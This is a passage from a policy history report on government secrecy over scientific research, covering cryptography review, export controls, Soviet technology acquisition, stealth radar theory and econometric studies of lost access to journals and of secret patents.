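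Inman's critics replied that weak commercial codes also endangered the country. Landau cites the Soviet grain purchases of 1972–73, in which Soviet buyers profited from listening to unencrypted telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture. Wallerstein also accepts that too much secrecy could harm national security if it left businesses unable to protect their data adequately.

The dispute sharpened in August 1980, when the NSF told Adleman that it could not fund the part of his research on cryptography and Inman telephoned to offer him NSA money instead. Adleman and others worried that the NSA would then classify the results. The NSF approved his grant that December, but its terms required him to withhold any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version.

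### The voluntary review

The NSA had tried to get a law limiting the publication of cryptography research, according to The Encryption Compendium, but Congress and the Carter administration were not receptive. At Inman's request, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group, made up of eight academics and the NSA's general counsel. None of the academics sought a security clearance. They rejected compulsory review, partly because without clearances they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

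Early in 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial of voluntary review. Authors who took part would send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. Authors who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. They could also ignore the NSA's advice.

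Davida, whose invention the government had tried to suppress three years earlier, was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge about real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. He believed the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". An NSF advisory committee also opposed the review, calling it a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's task of supporting basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

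The table gives the published counts of what the review did.

| Source | Papers submitted | Papers the NSA questioned | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau, about two years after the recommendations | 35 | 2 | Minor changes |
| Wallerstein, 1982 | About 46 | 2 | Settled to everyone's satisfaction |
| Office of Technology Assessment, for the period to 1984 | About 200 | 9 | Authors changed 6 and withdrew 3 |

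Landau's count is lower than Wallerstein's, although she seems to have written later, so one count is probably out of date or was made differently. By all three counts, the NSA left at least 94% of the papers alone.

Pierce nevertheless says that the review failed because researchers did not cooperate, and quotes a judgement that they had "all but officially ignored" it. That quotation comes from a book published in 1982, when the review had barely started. If the field was producing fewer than 100 papers a year, 200 submissions by 1984 would be most of its output. Cooperation was especially easy for MIT, which already sent the NSA all its cryptography papers when it sent them to colleagues for comment. This put no burden on the authors and gave the agency little chance to stop the papers from circulating.

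The NSA disliked the scheme for that reason. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper would reach a journal and the author's colleagues before any official had read it, as the RSA paper had. Breit's 1940 committee also had no legal power, but its members were fellow physicists, whereas cryptographers in 1981 had to trust an agency that often couldn't explain its objections.

Any effect on the amount of research is hard to see. Landau reports that NSF proposals in cryptology grew by 10%, the same as in other areas of theoretical computer science, though she thought it was too early to judge. Pierce mentions a scientist who turned down an NSF grant because he feared the NSA would control his work.

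It is unknown how long withdrawing the three papers delayed rival programs, because nobody outside the agency can say what was in them. Judging by the intervals in the table, others would probably have found the same results within a few years.

It is unclear when the review ended. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1987 that some participants thought it worked reasonably well. By then the review was losing much of its purpose, as companies and foreign universities took up cryptography. Differential cryptanalysis eventually became public largely through the work of two researchers in Israel, whom an American agreement did not cover.

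The NSA also tried to stop giving outsiders algorithms to study. In 1986 it announced that from January 1988 it would no longer certify products that used DES and would instead offer secret algorithms inside tamper-proof modules. Banks had already invested in DES. At congressional hearings in 1987, witnesses complained that the restrictions on the NSA's algorithms were disruptive.

### Source code in court

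In the 1990s the argument moved from papers to software. The export rules still covered encryption. In 1994 the State Department ruled that anyone could export the first edition of *Applied Cryptography*, which included printed source code, but refused permission to export a floppy disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish his encryption program, sued the government in 1995. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. An appeal court panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 to let people publish encryption source code on the internet with little more than a notice to officials. That April, a different appeal court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a lawsuit by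 the law professor Peter Junger.

The restrictions may have slowed the spread of good encryption products abroad, but they did not keep the mathematics from anyone, since RSA had been in print for more than twenty years.

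## American controls on unclassified research in the 1980s

The export rules that officials used against cryptographers covered far more than codes. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes two sets of rules. The State Department has licensed exports of weapons and related technical data under regulations dating from 1954. The Commerce Department has licensed exports of goods with both civilian and military uses under a series of laws beginning in 1949. Until the late 1970s, officials applied both sets mainly to hardware and obviously military documents, such as blueprints.

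In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should shift their focus from finished products to know-how, because a country that learns how to design and make a machine can produce thousands of them. Congress largely agreed, and in the Export Administration Act of 1979 it told the Pentagon to list the technologies that mattered most to the military. The list ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some of the people who had to comply with it couldn't read that part.

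Under the export rule on sharing technical data with foreigners, which had already alarmed cryptographers, an engineering professor teaching a Polish student might be exporting to Poland. In December 1980 the director of the Pentagon's programme on very fast integrated circuits raised the possibility of applying export rules to unclassified research. He also suggested allowing only citizens and immigrants to work on projects the programme paid for. Five university presidents replied that the only realistic way to contain the research was to classify all of it, which they thought would be self-defeating because most universities refused classified work and "the science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle".

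### How harmless facts might add up

Officials justified restricting unclassified information by arguing that a rival could combine harmless pieces of it into something useful. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) applies this argument to public databases of technical reports, in which each entry is unclassified but the entries "in the aggregate" may reveal American capabilities and weaknesses. For example, an engineer who found a radar's antenna size, wavelength and transmitter power in three separate reports could estimate its range.

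The argument is sound, but it supports only very broad restrictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs ten facts and has a 90% chance of getting each one without the open literature. If the Americans withhold one fact, the rival has a 90% chance of completing the set. If they withhold all ten, and the chances are independent, that chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Withholding a whole field might therefore work where withholding an occasional paper would do little, but it would also keep the research from American researchers. The Pentagon conceded that screening the databases might inhibit American research. Almost any fact could be one of the ten, so officials can't use the argument to decide where to stop.

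Assembling unclassified material also takes labour. Deutch, Killian and colleagues (1982) reported in *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* that perhaps 100,000 people in the Soviet Union were sorting and distributing unclassified technical material from abroad. They doubted that this was an effective way to get technology into weapons.

### Conferences and visitors

In February 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, officials told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence to admit scientists from the Communist bloc to a conference on bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. That month the State Department told the organisers of a larger meeting on fusion that it would refuse visas to eight Soviet scientists. The Pentagon's 1985 paper lists bubble memory among the Western technologies that the Soviets had acquired for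 use in tactical missiles, so the exclusion from the bubble memory conference either came too late or left them another source.

Universities received similar demands about individual visitors. In the autumn of 1980 the Commerce Department wanted Cornell to guarantee that an East European visiting its electrical engineers would learn only what was already public. Cornell thought this would be difficult and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew the invitation. A year later the State Department asked four universities to limit N. V. Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert, to theoretical work and to keep him away from all Pentagon-funded research. Stanford declined to receive him on those terms, and nobody found a compromise. In April 1982 customs officers confiscated a computer tape on its way to the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, objecting to the tape itself rather than its contents. It held the Science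 Citation Index, a guide to published papers.

The largest intervention came in August 1982 at a meeting of optical engineers in San Diego. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983) describes a Commerce Department telegram that arrived the night before the meeting and warned that some talks might break the export rules. The next morning, Pentagon officials called speakers to a hotel room one by one and asked whether the Pentagon had funded their work and whether their papers had been cleared. One engineer said nobody had told him to withdraw his papers, but he did so when he thought about the penalties for breaking the export laws.

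The National Academies put the number of withdrawn papers at more than 150 out of 626, while a newspaper report of the time, *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, put it at more than 90 out of about 500. One of the speakers, a University of Massachusetts physicist named Sakai, said that everything in his papers came from the open literature or from his group's own experiment. Most of the withdrawn papers came from government employees or Pentagon-funded researchers, so the Pentagon could have reviewed them months earlier.

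Any delay to the Soviets was probably short, because the Pentagon seems to have later cleared many of the papers for the printed proceedings. The visitors got those papers a few months late and could not ask questions about them. Authors also became more cautious. At a meeting in New Orleans the following February, an Army scientist withdrew an unclassified paper on optical fibres in missiles after the Army called the subject sensitive. The other two speakers also withdrew, and the organisers cancelled the session. Throughout the meeting, Hughes Aircraft had its own fibre system for guiding missiles on display in the exhibition hall, and the Army did not complain.

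### The Corson panel

By then the National Academies had set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, to find out how much the Soviets were getting from American science. The whole panel had secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and a new committee that pooled what the agencies knew about technology losses. Six members with higher clearances, including Deutch and Killian, then met twice more with intelligence officials.

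The panel heard of large losses of technology to the Soviets, who had bought or stolen hundreds of machines for making microelectronics, along with computers, missile guidance parts and laser mirrors. But the intelligence agencies could not show the panel any case in which information from an American academic source had damaged national security. According to the National Academies, none of the well-documented losses involved open scientific communication. Most of the evidence against universities concerned visitors who strayed from their agreed field or spent too long in the library. Deutch and colleagues remarked that most American researchers would look suspicious on their own campuses by those standards.

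The best-known estimate came from Admiral Inman, who had moved from the NSA to the CIA. In *Statement of Admiral B.R. Inman* (1982), he said that Soviet and East European intelligence services were involved in about 70% of what the Soviets acquired. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications, and "only a small percentage" came from direct exchanges between scientists and students.

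These figures sort the material by who collected it, so they don't show how much came from open publication. Intelligence officers used open methods as well as secret ones, and a KGB officer who photocopied a journal in a library would count towards the 70%. The panel concluded that universities and open communication were "a very small part" of the problem because no cases were known, but the agencies had hardly looked for any. Their joint committee had been given the job only in late 1981 and had not yet sorted its data by source.

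The agencies had looked hard only at visitors, because a government committee had been screening exchange programmes since the 1950s. The committee formally reviewed about 7% of them and judged that a third of those, or a little over 2% of the total, posed significant problems. The agencies still had no example of a Soviet weapon that had benefited from their visits, so the finding is fairly strong for visitors and a good deal weaker for published papers.

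The panel accepted that open publication had helped Soviet science in general. It argued for leaving most research alone because the United States stayed ahead by working faster, and controls would slow it down. Researchers need each other's results and criticism, and students learn by taking part in the research. The National Academies call staying ahead in this way "security by accomplishment" and prefer it to security by secrecy. In the terms used earlier, the panel thought that C, the time the leader loses through its own secrecy, would exceed the delay to the Soviets, but it didn't estimate either in months.

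The panel recommended restricting university research only if the technology met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from science to application. The technology had to have a direct military use, or involve production methods with both military and civilian uses. The Soviets had to stand to gain a significant military benefit soon. And the United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. The first and third conditions cover results where even a short delay could set back a rival's program, and the fourth covers results that a rival would take a long time to get elsewhere. The panel expected few projects to meet all four conditions. For projects that met them but did not warrant classification, it would have let the government bar certain foreigners from taking part and take up to 60 days to request changes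 to a paper, but the university would have made the final decision.

### The rule for fundamental research

The administration took three years to settle its policy. A working group of officials from several departments met up to three times a week in early 1983 but disbanded without agreeing on any of its seven drafts. In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), whose definition of fundamental research appeared at the start of this report.

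NSDD-189 states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it, and officials are supposed to decide this before they award the money. They may not otherwise restrict unclassified fundamental research, except as provided in applicable statutes. This is stricter with officials than the Corson panel had been, since it leaves no general grey area between classified and open research. But the exception for statutes is large because it includes export law.

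Later administrations kept the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it still applied, and it seems to be in force in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) finds that federal policy still generally encourages openness in basic and applied research, apart from classified work and some export-controlled data.

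Recent restrictions have focused more on who takes part in research than on what researchers publish. AAU, an association of American research universities, lists a 2025 defence act that bars Pentagon funding to universities that conduct fundamental research with listed foreign institutions, and a 2026 act that extends such limits. Researchers can therefore lose a grant because of a co-author even when they are free to publish the result. In January 2026 the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* announced further steps against foreign influence and theft in the fundamental research it funds. Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026) reports that the strategy called that August for "novel security solutions" across American science.

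### What the Farewell documents revealed

In 1981 a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell gave the West internal Soviet records of how Moscow collected foreign technology. The Pentagon published much of this material in a 1985 paper, in the same month that Reagan signed NSDD-189. The National Academies' 1987 *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* connects the paper to Farewell's records. The Corson panel had asked for evidence that traced Western information into Soviet weapons projects, and these records came much closer to providing it.

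Soviet weapons designers in twelve industries asked for particular documents or pieces of equipment. The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, turned the requests into lists, gave each item a priority and a budget, and assigned it to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), East European spy services, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the Academy of Sciences. Documents on the control system of the American space shuttle, for example, had a budget of over 50,000 roubles, or roughly $140,000. When the material arrived, the ministry that had ordered it judged its value, and the VPK reported the results each year to the country's leaders.

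| Measure, late 1970s and early 1980s | Figure |
|---|---|
| Documents acquired each year | About 100,000 |
| Share of documents that were unclassified | About 90% |
| Share of documents used in military research projects | About 20% |
| Share of the most significant acquisitions that were probably under some Western control | About 76% |
| Share of the most significant acquisitions that came from academic and similar open collectors | About 5% |

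Company, export or other controls covered some 10 to 20% of the unclassified documents, so roughly 72,000 to 81,000 documents a year were entirely open. Open material made up most of the collection by count, but the Soviets judged only a small part of what they acquired to be of the highest value, and only about a quarter of that part was free of Western controls. If the Soviets' own ratings are reliable, Inman and the Corson panel had been broadly right about exchanges.

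Documents from NASA and its contractors were the Soviets' most important unclassified source on aerospace, and the Pentagon credits them with saving years of work on the Soviet shuttle. Soviet collectors also had at least 35 scientific conferences on their lists, and credited one radar conference with improving circuit designs for satellite radars. The Soviets put the savings from seven leading conferences at about 100 man-years of work. By comparison, the two ministries that saved the most through the whole programme supposedly saved more than 100,000 man-years between 1976 and 1980.

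The number of universities on Soviet target lists rose from about 20 to over 60, but most of the requests involving them were for applied technology and engineering. The Pentagon thought the Soviets were weak in mass-producing devices, not in basic science. A rule that leaves fundamental research unrestricted but controls production methods fits that pattern of demand fairly well.

### Whether the Soviet estimates can be trusted

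The Soviet ministries claimed to have saved about 1.4 billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. They credited documents on the American F-18 fighter with saving five years and the equivalent of $55 million in developing a radar for Soviet fighters. When the Los Angeles Times (1985) covered the paper, Pentagon officials would not say how they had obtained such estimates.

Everyone who handled these savings estimates had a reason to prefer high ones. The collectors wanted credit, the VPK was reporting on its own programme, and the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls. The Pentagon accepts that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but calls the totals conservative because they probably left out capital costs such as buildings and equipment. The ministries that made the estimates had more mixed motives, since a ministry that reported saving a lot of work might have its next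 budget cut.

The figures are not very consistent. Two ministries had saved $800 million in research costs, which the Pentagon converts into over 100,000 man-years, or about $8,000 for each year of a scientist's time. For the F-18 radar, it converts part of a $55 million saving into just over 1,000 man-years. Either labour made up only about a seventh of that saving, or the two conversions used different methods.

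The savings also look less impressive against the programme's budget. In the late 1970s the VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion over five years, well above the 1.4 billion saved. It can't have spent the whole budget, because collectors filled only about a third of the orders each year. If spending was proportional to the orders filled, it came to about 0.8 billion roubles, and the programme made a modest profit, not counting the value of better weapons.

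The claimed savings in years are the most relevant to this report and the hardest to accept at face value. The Soviets claimed to have cut or shortened stages in 27% of roughly 5,000 projects a year, in some cases by two or three years. Yet the Pentagon says in the same paper that the basic time for fielding the new weapons "remains about the same". Designers apparently used the time they gained to build more sophisticated weapons, or lost it at a later stage. A ministry can therefore honestly report that a document saved five years of radar research even if the aircraft is not fielded any earlier.

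If thousands of projects a year had gained several years each, the Soviets should have been catching up. The 1985 paper reports that they were in at least one field, microelectronics, where the Western lead fell from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six. But it attributes most of this to more than 2,500 pieces of manufacturing equipment, not to papers. The National Academies panel of 1987 put the Soviets 5 to 10 years behind in most technologies with both military and civilian uses, and did not think the gap was closing. It suggested that relying on copies of older Western designs might keep them behind. It also found the Pentagon's separate study of the acquisitions' value unconvincing.

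The records are still good evidence of what the Soviets wanted and where they got it, but much weaker evidence of what withholding research could have achieved, because the largest claims involve stolen material. The 1987 panel says the Soviets used espionage to get the radar technology that let fighters find targets below them, and nobody would have published the stolen documents anyway. The Pentagon itself named excessive secrecy as one reason the Soviet Union remained so dependent on Western ideas.

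### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

In the best-known case of an unclassified publication helping a rival, Soviet research helped the United States. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked on radio waves in Moscow, published a short book called *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*. The US Air Force had it translated in 1971. Around 1975 Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, used the book's equations to help design an aircraft that radar could hardly detect. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's secret projects division, called the book the "Rosetta Stone" of stealth in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994).

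Radar cross section, σ, measures how well an object reflects radar. The range at which a radar can detect the object varies with the fourth root of σ, so cutting that range to a tenth requires reducing σ ten thousandfold. Small echoes that hardly matter on an ordinary aircraft therefore become important on a stealthy one.

A flat metal plate facing the radar reflects like a mirror. Its radar cross section is 4πA²/λ², where A is its area and λ is the wavelength, so a plate of one square metre has a cross section of about 14,000 square metres at a wavelength of 3 cm. Tilting the plate sends the main reflection in another direction, and much of what still returns to the radar comes from the plate's edges.

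The usual method of calculation, called physical optics, handled edges badly. It assumes that the electric current at each point on the lit surface is the same as it would be on an endless flat sheet. Near an edge this is wrong. Ufimtsev started from the exact solution, already known, for a wave striking an infinitely long wedge. He subtracted the physical-optics answer for the same wedge, which left the part due to the edge alone. He could then add this correction along each edge of a more complicated object:

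total echo = physical-optics echo + edge correction

Here the terms are wave fields, which can reinforce or cancel each other, and the strength of their sum determines the radar cross section.

Lockheed needed more than the book. Bill Schroeder, a mathematician there, suggested building the aircraft from flat panels, which simplified the problem enough for the computers of the time. Overholser's group wrote a program to add up the radar echoes. The company also had to measure models on a radar range, develop absorbent coatings and fit computerised controls, because the shape was too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided. It also needed the Pentagon to want such an aircraft and pay for it. A test aircraft flew in December 1977, and the F-117 first flew in June 1981.

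Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union, and engineers there could read his book thirteen years before Lockheed used it, but the country built no comparable aircraft during the Cold War. According to Rich, Ufimtsev said that senior Soviet designers had taken no interest in his theory. The Soviet authorities presumably allowed its publication because they saw no military use for it either.

Soviet secrecy would have had to last about thirteen years to make any difference, because the book came out in 1962 and the Americans did not need it until 1975. If they had found an equivalent by 1974, suppressing the book would not have delayed them at all. They were close to finding one. Joseph Keller of New York University published a different theory of edge diffraction in 1962. It gave infinite answers in certain directions, but other American researchers had repaired some of those faults by 1974. Lockheed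 could also have measured the echoes from edges and adjusted its designs by trial and error.

Rich's praise may overstate how much the book mattered. By some accounts, Overholser already had a working program and added Ufimtsev's corrections when its predictions for edges didn't match measurements. But engineers at Northrop, which built the B-2 stealth bomber, also relied on the theory and spoke of it enthusiastically. A reasonable guess is that without the book, American stealth aircraft would have arrived between a few months and a year or two later.

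A Soviet official in 1962 could have achieved even that delay only by singling out this book because of a use that nobody in his country was working on, or by restricting the whole subject, including results that Soviet radar engineers needed.

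## What statistical studies show about cutting off scientific knowledge

Each case so far has depended on a guess about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. For example, Ufimtsev's book may have brought American stealth aircraft forward by a few months or by two years, and we can't observe how Lockheed's programme would have gone without it. Economists have found situations in which many fields or inventions lost their readers at about the same time while similar ones kept theirs. Comparing the two groups gives an estimate of the effect that depends less on judgement about a single laboratory.

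These studies count papers, patents and citations rather than months of delay. They also provide more evidence about C, the time the leader loses through its own secrecy, than about how long a rival had to wait.

### Comparing two changes

The event that cuts off scientists' access to knowledge, often a war, also changes other things that affect how many papers they publish. Professors join the army and universities lose students, so counting papers before and after the loss of access doesn't isolate its effect. Researchers usually address this with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that lost access with the change in a group that didn't.

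| Papers per year | Before the war | During the war | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field that relied on enemy journals | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Field that relied on journals from home | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

During the war, the field that relied on enemy journals published 20 fewer papers a year, while the field that kept access to its journals published 12 fewer. Under this method, only the difference of 8 papers a year counts as the effect of losing the journals. With those journals, the first field would have published 38 papers a year, so losing them cut its output by about a fifth.

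This works only if both fields would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If they would have shrunk by the same percentage, the exposed field would have published 40 papers, and the effect would be 10 papers rather than 8. Nobody can observe which assumption is right, but researchers can check whether the two fields followed similar trends before the break.

### Allied and Central scientists, 1914–1930

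The First World War split the scientific world into the Allies (Britain, France and later the United States, among others) and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delay in journals passing between the two sides from arrival stamps in Harvard's library. A German chemistry journal that had taken about 26 days to arrive before the war took about 500 in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies and shut them out of most international conferences. The boycott ended in 1926, and by 1927 the journal was arriving almost as fast as before the war.

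The share of scientists' citations going to recent research from the enemy camp soon fell by about 85%. Most of the fall seems to come from scientists not knowing about the new work. Spite would presumably have reduced citations to enemy papers from before the war too, but those didn't drop in the same way. Scientists in neutral countries went on citing foreign research as before.

Iaria and colleagues studied how losing access to enemy research affected scientists' own work. They followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, using their papers in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930, and compared fields by how much each had relied on enemy research before the war. American biochemists made 32% of their citations to leading research to work from enemy countries, mainly Germany, compared with only 6% for American biologists. After 1914, each biochemist published about 0.15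 fewer papers a year than the comparison with biologists would predict, a fall of about a third. Physicists in Italy, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, published 55% fewer papers than they would have if they had relied only on leading research from home.

Losing access to the most cited papers reduced output the most. The estimates imply that if ten percentage points of a field's references had gone to enemy papers in the top 1% by citations, rather than to equally prominent papers from home, its scientists' yearly output fell by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scientists' output varied). The fall was 0.08 standard deviations for papers in the top 3% and 0.04 for those in the top 5%.

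The finding that a small number of papers produced most of the benefit seems to favour withholding a few results over withholding whole fields. But the ranking counts citations up to the present day, whereas an editor in 1914 would have had to recognise the top 1% of papers when they were submitted. Even McMillan and Abelson didn't see in 1940 how their own neptunium letter was relevant to fission.

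Iaria and colleagues also studied the effect on technology by searching American patents for words that scientists had introduced in the titles of their papers. "Magnetron", which an American physicist brought into the leading journals in 1923, appeared thousands of times in later patents, and the device greatly improved radar. Scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer such words after 1914. The search covered patents granted 15 to 30 years after each paper, partly because the digitised patents begin only in 1920. Still, a loss that took 15 years to affect technology would have made no difference to a race like the one for the atomic bomb, which the Soviets built four years after the Americans.

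### How far to trust the wartime estimate

The result holds up under several checks for whether the war harmed some fields more than others in ways unrelated to journals. Scientists who had relied on enemy research did not die at a higher rate than others, and leaving out chemists, who did the most weapons work, hardly changes the estimate. The same pattern appears within the United States, where there was no fighting. Before 1914, the fields that relied on enemy research had been gaining on the others, so the method may understate what they lost.

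Fields that had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have suffered, about half as much as those that had relied on enemy research. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, but for the top 1% of papers it is also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of losing enemy research. Journals from friendly countries were only slightly delayed, with *Nature* taking 27 days to reach Harvard during the war instead of 10. It is hard to see how a delay of two or three weeks could do half as much damage as was done when enemy journals were more than a year late. Cancelled conferences and visits may explain some of the harm. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918.

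The exposed fields also hadn't recovered by 1930, although the journals were back to normal by then. Scientists who miss several years of a fast-moving subject may never catch up, or something else may have been holding these fields back. The fall of a third is therefore best read as the combined effect of losing journals, meetings and colleagues for more than a decade.

Neither side lost access to the other's research simply because it had withheld its own. A country that stops publishing can still read its rival's papers unless the rival retaliates. The study therefore shows what a leading country might lose through retaliation. The Allies may have learned this from their own boycott. German scientists had won over 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, and citations fell somewhat more among Allied scientists than among Central ones.

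### Eleven thousand secret inventions

Patent secrecy comes closer to withholding as this report defines it, because a government stops its own inventors from publishing. The secrecy orders given to some cryptographers in the 1970s were part of a programme that had once been much larger. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office forbid inventors to disclose anything that might harm public safety or defence. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts 11,182 orders by June 1945, or roughly one for every 25 applications, compared with about one in 5,000 from 2005 to 2015. More than a third of radar applications from 1939 to 1945 that later became patents had been secret. At the end of November 1945 the office lifted all the orders at once except for fewer than 800, which mostly concerned nuclear energy.

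Officials picked out important inventions to keep secret, so patents that had been secret later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents in the same class and year. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore make secrecy look good for an invention. Gross instead compared long secrecy with short. An order on an application from 1940 delayed the patent by about two and a half years, but an order on one from 1945 hardly delayed it, since the programme was about to end. If officials chose inventions in much the same way throughout the war, differences between the early and late ones should come from the length of the secrecy.

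For inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the citation rates of other patents of the same age and class. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and it faded after that. Gross describes this as a lost generation of follow-on invention. Other inventors eventually returned to the subject, but they had missed several years of building on it.

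The orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross estimates that a firm whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with hardly any secret ones. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms. Some firms may have kept inventing without patenting, but that would have been easier for large firms than for small ones, so Gross thinks the small firms did cut back or change direction.

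Some evidence from the chemical industry suggests that secrecy also kept products off the market. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

The programme seems to have kept its secrets out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use jumped. This is useful evidence about K, the time until a rival gets the result anyway, but only for rivals who depended on published sources. Counting words in books would not detect a Soviet agent who had a copy of a radar report.

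### Secrecy orders since 1951

Gross can't observe much of what happened while the wartime inventions were still secret, because American patents didn't list the earlier patents they built on until 1947. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studies later secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which made the wartime power permanent. Its data cover patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose orders the government eventually lifted.

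Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so researchers looked instead at the older public patents that each secret invention had built on. Suppose two similar sensors each lead to an improved version, and the government keeps one improvement secret. If publishing an improvement helps other inventors, the sensor whose improvement was published should attract more follow-on inventions than the other.

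The study first paired 2,121 secret patents held by American owners with public patents from the same year and technical class, whose examiners had also handled secret applications. It then matched the older patents behind each group by class, year and number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so that both lines of work looked equally promising when the government imposed secrecy. This left 1,313 older patents with a secret successor and 3,176 without one.

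While an order was in force, follow-on inventions were 40% less frequent than in the matched lines. The orders lasted 4.1 years on average, and the shortfall continued after they ended. The shortfall was about as large among firms outside the defence industry, so military contractors filing fewer patents can't be the only explanation.

Because the matching was strict, only 725 of the 2,121 secret patents are represented in the final comparison. Inventions without a close public equivalent are the hardest to match, and they are also the ones a government would most want to hide. The 40% figure therefore applies to fairly ordinary secret inventions, and the loss from an exceptional one could be larger or smaller.

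Besides keeping people from reading about an invention, a secrecy order delays the patent and prevents the inventor from selling the invention to anyone who might learn how it works. Some of the lost follow-on work may come from these other effects. Legal scholars have long doubted that inventors learn much from patents, since lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible.

A change in the law in 2000 comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) explains that inventors could previously keep an application secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average. The Patent Office began publishing applications filed from 29 November 2000 after 18 months, which cut the secrecy by about two years. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, two studies of this change found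 that substantially more information flowed from patents afterwards. Another study found that inventors patented more in places where the Patent Office had opened a library. These changes did not alter patent rights, so people seem to learn from reading patents.

### How much of the loss slows the leader

By a rough calculation, if secrecy removed 40% of the follow-on work from one invention in 25, a country would lose 1.6% of all its follow-on invention. In radar, where secrecy affected about 38% of patents, the loss would be 15%. This calculation applies an estimate from the 1980s and 1990s to the 1940s and treats every invention as equally fruitful, although the secret ones were more fruitful than most. However, the technical classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. Gross concludes that the overall damage may have been limited, though there is no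 clean comparison group to confirm this.

The loss also fell mostly on people outside the war effort. Gross found no detectable effect on citations to inventions by firms and universities that held contracts with the government's wartime research office. These contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with others who needed it, especially military suppliers. The small firms' decisions to give up on a technology did real harm to the American economy but probably did little to slow the radar programme. So C, which counts only the leader's delay in the race itself, may have been close to zero for wartime radar.

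C would be larger where a government shares less with its own researchers. Under compartmentalisation, even people with clearance see only what their job requires. The patent studies can't measure the effect of this, but some of the earlier cases give an idea of it. Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's correction, and GCHQ took years longer than academics to turn the idea of public-key encryption into a working method, though secrecy may not have been the only reason.

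### Turning lost papers into lost months

It is tempting to read a fall in output of a third as a programme running a third slower. If a project would have taken T months and loses a share f of its output, it now takes T/(1 − f) months, so the delay is:

delay = T × f / (1 − f)

For a project of 24 months and a loss of one third, the delay is 12 months. But this requires several assumptions:

- Papers or patents have to measure progress towards the goal.
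- The project's staff have to lose as much as the average scientist in the study.
- Research has to be the bottleneck from start to finish, with no waiting for uranium or factories.
- The government can't respond by hiring more people.

The delay depends heavily on how long research holds up the project and how many researchers the government adds. If research holds up the project for only 8 of the 24 months, and the government adds 25% more equally productive researchers, the research takes 8 ÷ (⅔ × 1.25), or 9.6 months, and the delay is 1.6 months instead of 12. With 50% more researchers, there is no delay.

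A government can respond to a missing result by putting its best people on the problem. The biochemists of 1917 had no one to do that for them. They worked in separate universities on problems they chose themselves, and if a German result didn't reach them, they could work on something else. Scientists in a bomb programme have to find the missing result or a way around it, and they usually try hard to do so.

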